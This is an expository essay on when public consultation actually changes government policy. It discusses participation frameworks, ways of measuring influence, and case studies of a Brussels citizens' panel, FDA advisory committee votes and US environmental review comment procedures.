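# When public consultation on AI changes policy and when it is symbolic

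## What consultation is for and how its influence is measured

Public consultation is any organised process in which a government asks people outside it for views or advice before making a decision. Governments have consulted on medicines, roads and housing for decades, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI). They have invited written comments on AI strategies and on copyright, appointed expert panels, hosted international summits, and asked companies and academics to help write technical rules. The responses do not necessarily change policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared calls for comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that officials did not appear responsive to the few people who took part.

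A consultation has influence if it changes the government's decision or the reasons the government gives for it. Influence can't be observed directly, because nobody can see what the same government would have decided without consulting anyone. A consultation is symbolic if nothing the participants could have said would have changed the decision. Many consultations are neither influential nor symbolic. For example, a panel may change nothing by endorsing a plan the government already favoured, even though the panel's opposition would have stopped the plan.

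### Five forms and one path

An open call for comment invites anyone to send written views on a question or proposal by a deadline. An advisory committee is a panel of outsiders, standing or temporary, that gives a public body non-binding advice. The panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines have one of the longest records. A summit brings ministers, company executives and sometimes campaigners together for a few days and usually closes with a declaration or voluntary pledges. In joint drafting, officials or independent chairs write a text over several rounds with the people it will affect, as the European Union did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models. A citizens' assembly is a group picked by lottery to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

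Forms of consultation differ most in how participants are recruited, but they share the same basic steps. Someone sets a question, people come forward or officials choose them, someone summarises what they said, and someone makes a decision and may give reasons for it. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) follows one small citizens' panel through the whole process. In autumn 2017 the Brussels Regional Parliament recruited 40 residents by stratified lottery to advise on a ten-year transport plan. The regional transport administration and its consultants had already fixed the plan's main headings. Over four days the residents heard experts, deliberated and wrote a resolution containing 74 ideas. A parliamentary commission turned this into a resolution of the parliament, which went to the minister for mobility in mid-2018, and the administration worked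 it into the plan. The regional government approved a first version in April 2019 and, after an election and a change of minister, a final version in March 2020.

Influence can be lost at any of these points, starting with the question. Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods in the 1960s repeatedly found that mothers wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein (1969) pointed out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* that most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free prepaid health insurance was possible. In Brussels, influence was at risk later, when the citizens' text had to be turned into a parliamentary one. Several parties disliked its conclusions, and the parliament's president had difficulty getting the conversion through.

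The Brussels residents had asked for a road toll that only drivers from outside the region would pay. Officials replaced it with a charge per kilometre for everyone. They told Vrydagh in interviews that they did so because they believed European law ruled out the distinction and because local drivers made up a large share of the traffic. He recommends that governments justify such changes in public, so that participants can see how officials considered their ideas.

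### The ladder and the spectrum

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She defined participation as a redistribution of power towards people who had none, and arranged eight kinds of citizen involvement as the rungs of a ladder. The bottom two, which she classed as non-participation, are manipulation, where officials seat citizens on rubber-stamp committees, and therapy, where officials treat a complaint as a defect in the person complaining. Above them are informing, consultation and placation, which she called degrees of tokenism because citizens may speak or even advise while officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens a real share of the decision.

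Her example of consultation at its worst is a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a Model Cities grant application. Residents demanded to know why they had had no part in writing it. The officials responded by asking for a show of hands on each component, such as who favoured a health clinic and who opposed one. An observer thought it "a little like asking who favors motherhood". She places Denver on the same rung. Planners there had assumed that residents who bought from expensive local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash welfare cheques. The planners gave up the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. Citizens in Denver had no more formal power than those in New Haven, so the rung alone does not determine how much influence a consultation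 has.

Practitioners today more often use the Spectrum of Public Participation, which the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) publishes. Its five levels are ordered from least to most public impact on the decision, and each has a goal and a promise (IAP2, 2022).

| Level | Goal of the public body | Promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced, objective information | To keep them informed |
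| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, and to tell people how their input affected the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand their concerns | To reflect those concerns in the options, and to tell people how their input affected the decision |
| Collaborate | Work as partners on every part of the decision, including the options | To build advice into the decision as far as possible |
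| Empower | Hand over the final decision | To carry out what the public decides |

Arnstein meant her ladder as a criticism of officials, while IAP2 meant its spectrum as a planning tool for them. IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum* treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, time and resources. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* objects that the spectrum presents participation only at its most constructive. The spectrum also leaves out what happens when an agency breaks its promise to the public. Levels below the last transfer little power, since the agency remains the final decision-maker even when it collaborates, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*.

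Still, outsiders can check the promise made at the "consult" level, because they can see whether an agency tells people what it did with their input. Aaronson and Moreno used the spectrum to assess public consultation on AI and found that the three governments fell short on feedback.

IAP2 has been rethinking the scheme. Canadian practitioners asked for stronger promises to the public, according to IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025), and a working group sent proposals to the international body in late July 2026. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, the main changes are that "Inform" would no longer be a level, since one-way communication gives the public no influence, and "Consult" would become "Providing Input". Every process would also have to state how much influence the public has and what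 the decision-makers commit to in return. IAP2 had not adopted the proposals when the consultant wrote.

### What governments want from it

Officials consult the public to gain information, win legitimacy, find out who will object, buy time and share blame. Most consultations serve several of these aims at once, and some aims require the public to have more influence on policy than others do.

Gathering information is the most demanding purpose of consultation. Denver's planners gained something from asking because they were prepared to act on the answer. An official who would do the same thing whatever people said learns nothing useful for that decision, though the answers may help with a later one.

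Legitimacy is easier to gain, because a government can get it from a consultation without changing its plan. The Brussels transport administration was under heavy attack in the press when it drafted a plan hostile to cars, and the residents' resolution let it argue that ordinary people, not just experts, wanted the change. One of the plan's drafters called the resolution "a godsend". Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA also cites favourable committee votes in public statements to bolster its credibility. However, participants who find that their advice had no effect may withdraw from later exercises or from politics altogether.

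Policymakers can use consultation to find out who will object to a plan, and they may then change it. The Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking*, a review of research on the impact of participation, gives the example of a large public meeting on plans for rebuilding part of Manhattan. Participants firmly rejected the plans, and the planners redrew them. But a ministry may instead use what it learns about its opponents to prepare its defence and leave the plan unchanged.

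The best evidence on the use of consultation to delay decisions or avoid blame comes from public inquiries, which look back at a disaster or scandal but follow much the same path as an advisory committee. British ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, set its terms and resources, appoint the chair, and then accept or reject its recommendations (Flinders 2024, *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*). Critics have long suspected them of using inquiries to put off awkward subjects. *Reflection in the shadow of blame*, a 2010 study of British decisions on whether to appoint an inquiry after a crisis, gives this suspicion some statistical support. It found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced the choice. No legal mechanism makes ministers carry out the recommendations, and the New Statesman (2025) reported that it is mainly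 survivors and victims who press for them. An inquiry can delay a decision or help ministers avoid blame without having any influence on policy.

Even so, consultation is risky for a government that wants only political cover, because a panel may reach conclusions the government doesn't want. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, on expert commissions in Chile, argues that governments hold back from appointing them when the disadvantages of handing authority to experts may outweigh the benefits.

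### Dropped, altered, added

Consultation can influence a decision in three main ways. The government may drop a proposal, alter it, or adopt one it had not been considering. Denver's planners did two of these at once when they dropped consumer education and took up credit institutions.

Dropped, altered and new proposals leave different traces. A dropped proposal is the easiest to spot if the government had published it, because outsiders can compare the published version with the outcome. If officials abandon an idea before publishing anything, outsiders may never learn that it existed. Alterations are common, but their importance is hard to judge because a changed definition can matter more than a deleted chapter, and counting changes gives both the same weight. The source of a new proposal can be unclear, since the same idea may have reached the minister from a lobbyist, a rival party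 or the ministry's own staff.

Vrydagh used a finer scheme of the same kind, developed with Didier Caluwaerts, to sort the 74 Brussels ideas. He first established what the decision-makers had wanted before the panel met, using the governing coalition's 2014 agreement and the election programme of the minister's party. Those documents already contained 31 of the ideas. Another 13 added something to a policy in the documents, and 30 were new. None would have reversed the government's course or made it abandon a plan.

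### Four ways of measuring influence

The simplest way to measure influence is the **agreement rate**, which is how often the decision matches the advice. It needs no access to private deliberations and works across hundreds of cases. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008), a review of methods for studying lobbying, adds that this approach can pick up influence nobody saw, such as a private conversation, because the result should still show in the outcome. Its weakness is that it also picks up everything else that pushed the decision in the same direction, so researchers who rely on it tend to overestimate influence.

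The figure also depends on what counts as a match. Forty-eight of the 74 Brussels ideas, or 65%, had some counterpart in the first version of the transport plan. When Vrydagh excluded partial matches, 32 were left, or 43%. One partial match was a request that the police pay more attention to road safety, for which the plan included only a small cycling unit. A simple count also gives every item the same weight, so it would understate the success of Dür's hypothetical group, which gets its way on only a fifth of the issues but doesn't care about the rest.

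**Comparing the draft with the final text.** A published draft supplies part of what an agreement rate lacks, a record of what the government intended before it heard from people. Researchers have used this method on US environmental studies in particular. However, a text can also change between versions for reasons other than consultation. In Brussels, the number of matching ideas rose from 48 to 55 between the first and final plans, but Vrydagh's interviews suggested that citizens' influence had not grown. The late negotiations focused on technical details, where citizens' general ideas had little effect. The final plan included more of their themes because it had a longer section explaining its motives.

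Comparing the draft with the final text can also miss influence. Officials who expect an outcry may soften the draft before they publish it, and Dür suggests that the European Commission does this with farm lobbies when it proposes agricultural reform. Opposing groups may also cancel each other out. If industry pushes to weaken a rule and campaigners push to strengthen it, the text may stay the same, although it would have changed if only one side had taken part.

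One way to measure influence is to ask officials what moved them, or to read the response that a government publishes after a consultation. Officials know about channels of influence that no document records. But they may want to appear open to the public or independent of lobbyists, and they tend to remember events as tidier than they were. Participants are no more reliable. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups. This method therefore measures perceived influence, which may be quite different from actual influence.

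In Brussels, the plan fully adopted seven ideas that were new to the minister's agenda, but the officials who drafted it could not recall learning anything new from the panel. They were transport specialists and had probably met the ideas before, even if the minister's party programme did not contain them. They did remember that the panel's resolution helped politically, because the minister could show it to reluctant parties that believed the public was attached to its cars. The plan then passed without fierce opposition. Vrydagh thinks it unlikely that anyone would have dared to propose such an ambitious reform if the panel had supported the status quo. If he is right, the panel mainly affected whether the plan passed, which a comparison of texts could not have shown.

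Researchers can measure a consultation's influence by reconstructing the decision, a method political scientists call process-tracing. They use documents and interviews to establish what each side wanted at the outset, who had access to whom, how officials responded, and whether the outcome changed, testing rival explanations at each step. This method comes closest to showing what would have happened without the consultation. It is slow, so it covers few cases, and those tend to be contentious ones that had already attracted attention.

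Process tracing tends to understate influence, whereas agreement rates tend to overstate it. When a link in the chain is missing because the crucial meeting left no record, a strict researcher concludes that there was no influence. Judgements of degree are also unreliable. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that achieved its aim of blocking a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The study still found the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Because the two methods err in opposite directions, Dür recommends combining them, but concedes that no rule settles what to do when they disagree. The amount of work involved is another obstacle. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe a project that followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities, and few studies have attempted anything on that scale.

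### Why agreement is not influence

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the government's decision matches the advice it received. Consultation influences a decision when the government decides differently than it would have without asking. The agreement rate leaves out what the government would have done without asking, so a high rate can occur whether or not consultation changed the decisions.

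The advisers may have persuaded the government, in which case A differed from D₀, the government moved, and agreement reflects influence. But advisers who read the same evidence as the officials and have similar training will often reach the same conclusion separately, so D₀ and A may have been equal from the start. The FDA's actions matched 88% of its drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021, and Daval and colleagues could not tell from the votes which explanation was correct.

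Agreement can also be high because a body that decides when to seek advice can consult on safe questions and hold back awkward ones. If an agency expects its advisers to object to 30 of its 100 decisions and consults only on the other 70, it may report near-perfect agreement even though its advisers would have opposed almost a third of what it did. The rate is accurate for the cases the panel saw, but it leaves out the ones that matter for judging the panel's influence.

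Finally, the government may have picked the panel to fit the decision. Arnstein describes citizen committees in American urban renewal, to which housing officials invited members of the local elite. At the meetings, the officials "educated, persuaded, and advised the citizens, not the reverse", and the committees' support then helped promote the plans. Measuring influence by how often a panel and the government agree would have given these committees a high score.

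A record of what the government wanted beforehand does a good deal to separate these cases. In Brussels it changes the picture considerably:

| Relation to the decision-makers' earlier agenda | Ideas | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already on it | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Added to something on it | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The government fully adopted about two-thirds of the panel's ideas that it already held and under a quarter of the new ones. This suggests cherry-picking, although the government rejected some ideas for legal or practical reasons. At least 20 of the 32 ideas it adopted in full would have been adopted even if the panel had never met.

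An agreement rate can be a poor guide to a consultation's influence, as an invented example shows. Two ministries are planning rules for AI systems that screen job applicants, and each starts with ten draft rules. The first appoints a panel of people whose opinions it already knows and asks them to vote on each rule. The panel backs nine and opposes one. The ministry enacts all ten, as the minister had decided before the first meeting, gives reasons its staff had already written, and reports an agreement rate of 90%. The second ministry publishes its draft in an open call and receives ten clear demands for change. It rejects six and accepts four: it drops an exemption for small firms, requires audits every year instead of every five, and adds a right for rejected applicants to see their scores and a public register of failed audits, neither of which its officials had considered. Its agreement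 rate is 40%, but it would not have made any of the four changes without the call.

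## Putting a question to an expert panel: FDA advisory committees

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its own scientists review the evidence, and the agency can also put a question to a panel of outsiders. Most panel members are doctors and medical researchers, usually joined by one person who speaks for consumers and one who speaks for patients. They meet in public and vote on the record, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. The agency publishes both the votes and its decisions, so researchers have compared the two across hundreds of cases.

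### One meeting from start to finish

On 23 and 24 July 2026 a panel met to advise the FDA on whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, could use seven peptides as ingredients. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some people inject these seven to build muscle, heal injuries or gain energy. The FDA had not approved any of them as a drug. In 2023 it had put more than a dozen peptides on a list of substances that pharmacies should not compound, because of the risk of allergic reactions, kidney damage and tumour growth. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department (HHS) includes the FDA, has called himself a "big fan" of peptides and wanted to make them easier to get. The meeting followed all the usual steps, but it was far from typical.

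The FDA first decides whether to hold a meeting and who will attend. Permanent members usually serve for several years, and officials add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* that temporary members filled 658 of the 1,315 voting seats in 88 meetings on drugs between 2017 and 2021. Officials therefore fill about half of a typical panel when they already know what it will vote on.

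The FDA published the list of members for the July meeting on 29 June. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, that earlier panels on peptides had consisted of academics and researchers, but most of the new members prescribed, produced or promoted peptides. In *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026), BioCentury counted seven members with ties to peptide businesses. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that some FDA officials objected that members had worked for such businesses and clinics.

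Officials also write the question. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a good deal even for the same kind of decision: some panels voted on whether the evidence supported approval, others on whether the FDA should delay it. In July the members had to vote on adding each peptide to the "503A bulks list", a register of ingredients that compounders may use. The FDA tied each peptide to a medical purpose. The panel considered BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis, for example, whereas Kennedy had described taking it for a muscle injury.

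Next, staff publish briefing papers with the evidence and their own reading of it. FDA scientists posted the July papers on the same day as the list of members and advised against all seven peptides for lack of evidence, according to HealthDay (2026).

The public can usually comment too. Fortune (2026) reported that the FDA received more than 1,900 comments before the meeting, including some from doctors and patients who vouched for peptides. At the meeting, more than two dozen doctors, lawyers and peptide entrepreneurs urged the panel to widen access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One wellness clinic owner argued that people would use peptides anyway, and that those from American pharmacies would be safer than unvetted imports.

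Then the members vote. On the first day they backed four peptides by narrow majorities (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*), and by the end of the second day they had backed six of the seven. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called it "highly unusual" for a panel to vote against the advice of the FDA's staff.

After a vote the FDA normally reviews the discussion and the comments and makes its own decision, but in this case HHS decided. On 28 October the department announced that it would not take action against pharmacies or doctors who compounded six peptides under certain conditions while the FDA worked on the formal list. HHS had at first wanted the FDA to write a regulation adding peptides to that list. It fell back on non-enforcement after FDA officials warned that their scientists would not support a regulation, according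 to *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (Perrone, 2026). FDA staff did help draft the non-enforcement policy, and at their suggestion HHS required pharmacies to buy ingredients from FDA-registered factories, verify their chemical identity and collect reports of side effects.

The panel and the government agreed almost completely, but the panel may have had little influence. Kennedy had supported wider access before it met. In HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), he cites the panel's meetings, along with data on use, as evidence of "significant interest" in peptides, but does not claim that the members found them safe. HHS exempted six peptides, as many as the panel had backed, and omitting the seventh may be the vote's only visible effect. The influence of the FDA's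 scientists is easier to trace, although they lost the argument over access. They helped turn a planned regulation into a policy that HHS can withdraw at any time, and they added conditions to it.

The case also shows that a panel may be advising an official who does not have the final say. Federal law gives authority over drug regulation to the health secretary, who normally delegates it to the FDA. "The secretary can do anything they want," former FDA head Janet Woodcock told ProPublica. She recalled that in 2011 an earlier secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had overruled the agency's decision to lift age limits on an emergency contraceptive, a move a judge later found arbitrary. Outside groups could also reach officials without going through the panel. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that in the week before HHS announced its policy,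 White House officials reviewing the draft met a group that promotes peptides, an association of compounding pharmacies, a consumer organisation and the telehealth company Hims & Hers.

HHS has left the formal question to future FDA rulemaking. It published the new policy on 30 October, when the policy was already in use, and took comments for two weeks. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a campaign group, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the July vote, arguing among other things that officials broke the law on advisory committees when they rebuilt the panel. As of July, the FDA planned to bring five more peptides to the panel in February 2027.

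### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. In 314 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug, approve a new use for an existing one, take a safety measure, or withdraw an approval that the FDA had granted early. The researchers excluded ties, votes that a later vote replaced, and a few cases they couldn't classify. By November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%. The rates were similar for new drugs (88%), new uses (89%) and safety measures (88%). These figures exclude votes on compounding, the subject of the peptide panel.

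New drugs make up 207 of the 298 votes:

| Panel's vote | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 142 | 5 | 147 |
| Against approval | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 162 | 45 | 207 |

The panels and the FDA agreed on 182 drugs (142 + 40), a rate of 0.88. But they would often have agreed by chance, because the panels voted for 71% of the drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If the FDA had ignored the votes and approved 78% of the drugs at random, both would have said yes to about 0.71 × 0.78 = 0.56 of the drugs and no to about 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.06, an agreement rate of 0.62.

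Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.88 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. The kappa for the panels and the FDA was about two-thirds, which counts as "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb. The high agreement rate therefore isn't just a by-product of approving most drugs, but neither measure can show that the panels persuaded the FDA.

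The FDA approved 97% of drugs after a favourable panel vote and still approved a third after a negative one. A favourable vote usually matches what the company wants, and may match what the reviewers already think, so the 60 negative votes are a better test of whether a panel can stop an approval.

Few researchers have tried to separate influence from agreement. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026) and found only one that set out to estimate the effect of the votes. In that study, Lavertu and Weimer analysed decisions from 1997 to 2006 and found that when a larger share of members voted for a drug, the FDA was more likely to approve it and did so faster, after accounting for other features of the drug and its politics. This is consistent with influence, but a drug with better trial results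 would also win more votes and be more likely to get approval, and a statistical model may not capture all of that difference.

### Which side is stricter

Studies differ on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its panels when it departs from their advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that 22% of the FDA's final actions went against the panel. In three quarters of these cases the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found the opposite for new drugs, where the FDA approved something the panel had voted against in 20 of 25 disagreements.

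Most of the conflict comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote. Daval and colleagues did that too, but also followed every drug to November 2022, nearly eight years after the vote on average. Their own figures for new drugs reverse direction between the two dates:

| When they counted | Panel for, FDA had not approved | Panel against, FDA had approved | Share of disagreements with FDA stricter |
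|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| November 2022 | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The one-year figure is almost the same as the 75% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Kappa also hardly changes, at 0.69 after one year. Over time, the FDA approved most of the drugs it had held back after a favourable vote, which reduced the number of disagreements, but it also approved more of the drugs that panels had opposed, which increased it. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

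An approval several years after a negative vote doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its panel, because the company may have produced new evidence. One panel advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and the FDA waited. Two other panels gave similar advice on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in. A simple count of approvals after negative votes treats all three cases the same, even though the FDA followed the panel's advice in the first.

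Follow-up time doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Daval and colleagues' rate of disagreement on new drugs was 14% after one year, well below Zhang and colleagues' 22%. The mix of cases may account for some of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues also counted medical devices and found disagreement more common on safety measures than on approvals.

They also tested several factors that people often suspect of influencing the FDA. Public speakers' statements, members' conflicts of interest and media coverage were not associated with whether the agency departed from the panel's advice. But speakers or conflicts may still have influenced the panel's own vote, which this comparison would miss. If a speaker persuaded both the panel and the agency, the two would agree and the speaker's influence would go undetected.

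### The power not to ask

These rates cover only the questions the FDA chose to ask. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, and votes on new drugs fell from 26 to 8. The share of new drugs that a panel reviewed before approval dropped from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite. The FDA followed panels about as often at the end of the period as at the start, but it no longer sought their advice on most new drugs.

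The decline has several possible causes. Meetings are expensive and take a lot of preparation, the pandemic disrupted the agency's work, and officials may have come to rely more on their own reviewers. Forrest and colleagues raise the possibility that the FDA convenes fewer panels to protect its reputation. If it avoids panels that might embarrass it, the 88% figure overstates their influence.

There is some evidence against that suspicion. Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA tended to consult when a drug was novel, the politics were sensitive or its own staff lacked capacity. An agency that brings its hardest cases to a panel should see more disagreement than one that brings a random sample. But their data end in 2006, before the steep decline, and provide little information about which drugs the FDA has kept away from panels since.

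The FDA also decides whether to put a question to a panel again. Of 325 meetings with a vote on a regulatory question, only eight revisited a question that an earlier panel had answered. In six of the eight, the first panel had voted against a drug and the second voted for it. The FDA approved 26 drugs that a panel had at first opposed, including these six. For the other 20, nobody asked the members whether the new evidence had changed their minds.

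During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA's vaccine panel declined to endorse a third Pfizer dose for the general public. A few months later the agency authorised one without reconvening the panel, so members had no chance to say whether newer evidence had changed their view. Daval and colleagues' 88% figure excludes this case because it covers only the drug committees.

### Overruling a panel: Aduhelm

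Even when the FDA consults a panel and gets a clear answer, it can decide the other way. In November 2020 a panel voted almost unanimously against Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, citing serious doubts about its effectiveness and safety. The FDA approved it in June 2021 through a route called accelerated approval, which accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the clearing of amyloid plaques from the brain. The agency had not asked the panel to vote on whether that sign was good enough.

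Three panel members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study of FDA votes. A congressional inquiry found that the review had been "atypical" and that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

The vote did not stop the approval, but it made the decision easier to criticize. An open meeting puts trial data on the public record that might otherwise stay confidential, and a recorded vote lets critics compare the panel's advice with the agency's decision. Daval and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that an agency may damage its reputation when it overrules its advisers without good reasons. That risk may deter officials in other cases, and if it does, panels have some influence that appears in the data only as agreement between panel and agency.

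In 2016, before the Aduhelm case, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite a negative committee vote and after a strong campaign by patients. Forrest and colleagues recount that the director of the FDA's drug centre also overruled the agency's own scientific reviewers, citing a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. Advice on the evidence can have little effect when the official who decides is weighing other concerns.

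### Few panels in 2025, a return in 2026

The FDA held only seven advisory meetings on drugs in 2025 and went against the panel's vote in three, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, which draws on figures from the investment bank Jefferies. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement at 43%, compared with 16% for 2020–2024.

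Seven cases are too few to show that the FDA had become less willing to listen. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven. The drop in the number of meetings is better evidence of a change. The FDA held seven in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year in 2021–2024, and all seven had taken place by the time George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September that he was thinking of abandoning panels on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a great deal of work for the company and the agency. Tidmarsh later seemed to back away from this and resigned in November, but Jefferies saw no new panels for the rest of the year.

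The agency tried another format that summer, it called them "expert panels". One discussed antidepressants in pregnancy and the other hormone treatment for menopause. Medical experts criticised both as one-sided. "It seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion," Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace. If she is right, officials could learn little from the panels they didn't already believe.

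In 2026 a new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of advisory committees and planned to ask them about disputed decisions made under his predecessor, Marty Makary, according to BioCentury. How often the FDA seeks advice thus changed twice in about a year, depending on who was in charge. Two months after the peptide meeting, on 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members. It published one notice for scientists and other professionals across all committees with current or expected vacancies, and another for consumer representatives.

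### Who speaks for patients and consumers

The FDA has long screened scientists on its panels for financial ties to drug companies. It has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives, many of whom belong to charities and campaign groups that take money from the industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) measured how common such memberships were.

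They listed the 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives at 234 voting meetings of 12 drug committees from 2013 to 2022, then searched online for other groups these people belonged to. A group counted only if the person led it or worked with it repeatedly in the year of the meeting. Attending an annual event or giving money was not enough. They then checked the groups' annual reports and websites for donations from drug companies in the same year.

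At 38% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had an active role in a group that drug companies funded. Patient representatives had such ties at 25.8% of meetings and consumer representatives at 17.4%. At 10.7% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The rates varied widely between committees. A consumer representative had such ties at 88.9% of the meetings on nervous system drugs, while no patient representative had them at any meeting of the committee on skin and eye drugs.

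The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug company money in any year when they could not find its donors. An earlier study of meetings from 2009 to 2012 found ties through patient groups in only 9% of appearances, but it covered a narrower range of organisations and roles.

Much of this was not visible to the public. Representatives often did not mention the groups at the meeting, and even when they did, the public could not find out who funded the groups. The FDA may have known more, because members must tell it about relationships that could make them look partial. It can then give them a waiver to take part anyway. It has issued such waivers for 27% of meetings and has never published one. But members may not have reported some ties, because the relevant part of the disclosure form is headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of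 the form and does not mention advocacy groups.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes. A representative usually has one vote among about 15, so that vote would matter mainly when the panel is closely divided, though members can also sway one another in discussion. Research on the panels' other conflicts has found little effect. Besides the result from Zhang and colleagues, a study of cancer drug panels from 2000 to 2014 found no significant link between members' financial conflicts and their votes. The nervous system committee, which had the highest rate of ties among consumer representatives, voted heavily against Aduhelm. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend that the FDA revise the form to ask directly about advocacy groups and publish the waivers it grants.

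## Written comments and the duty to answer them: environmental reviews

Anyone may comment on an American environmental review, whereas the FDA decides when to consult a panel and who will sit on it. From the late 1970s until 2025, federal regulations required agencies to answer every substantive comment in writing. The reviews are based on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970 and applies to any project that a federal agency carries out, funds or approves, such as a dam, a pipeline or a plan for a national forest. The agency must study the environmental effects before it decides, but it remains free to choose a harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

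### From notice to decision

Fewer than 1% of agency actions get a full environmental impact statement, as Xuereb (2026) notes in *The Price of Speed*. Agencies handle about 95% through categorical exclusions, which are lists of routine work that normally does little harm, and most of the rest through a short environmental assessment.

To prepare an environmental impact statement, the agency first publishes a notice of intent and asks the public which effects and options it should study, a stage known as scoping. It then writes a draft, which describes the project, several alternatives (such as a smaller size or a different technology) and the likely effects of each, and gives the agency's reasons for the alternative it prefers (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019, *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*). The public typically has 45 days to comment.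 The agency replies to the comments, revises the draft and publishes a final statement. About 30 days later, it can issue a record of decision, which names the chosen alternative, explains the choice and lists any measures to limit the damage, known as mitigation. Opponents can then sue.

The old regulations let an agency answer a substantive comment either by changing its analysis or by explaining why the comment didn't warrant a change, according to McElfish (2009), in *NEPA and Liberty, Now and Forever*. Agencies answer each distinct issue, so a letter that raises five issues calls for five answers, while a hundred letters about the same issue need only one, as an official of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility explains in the group's *Public Comments*.

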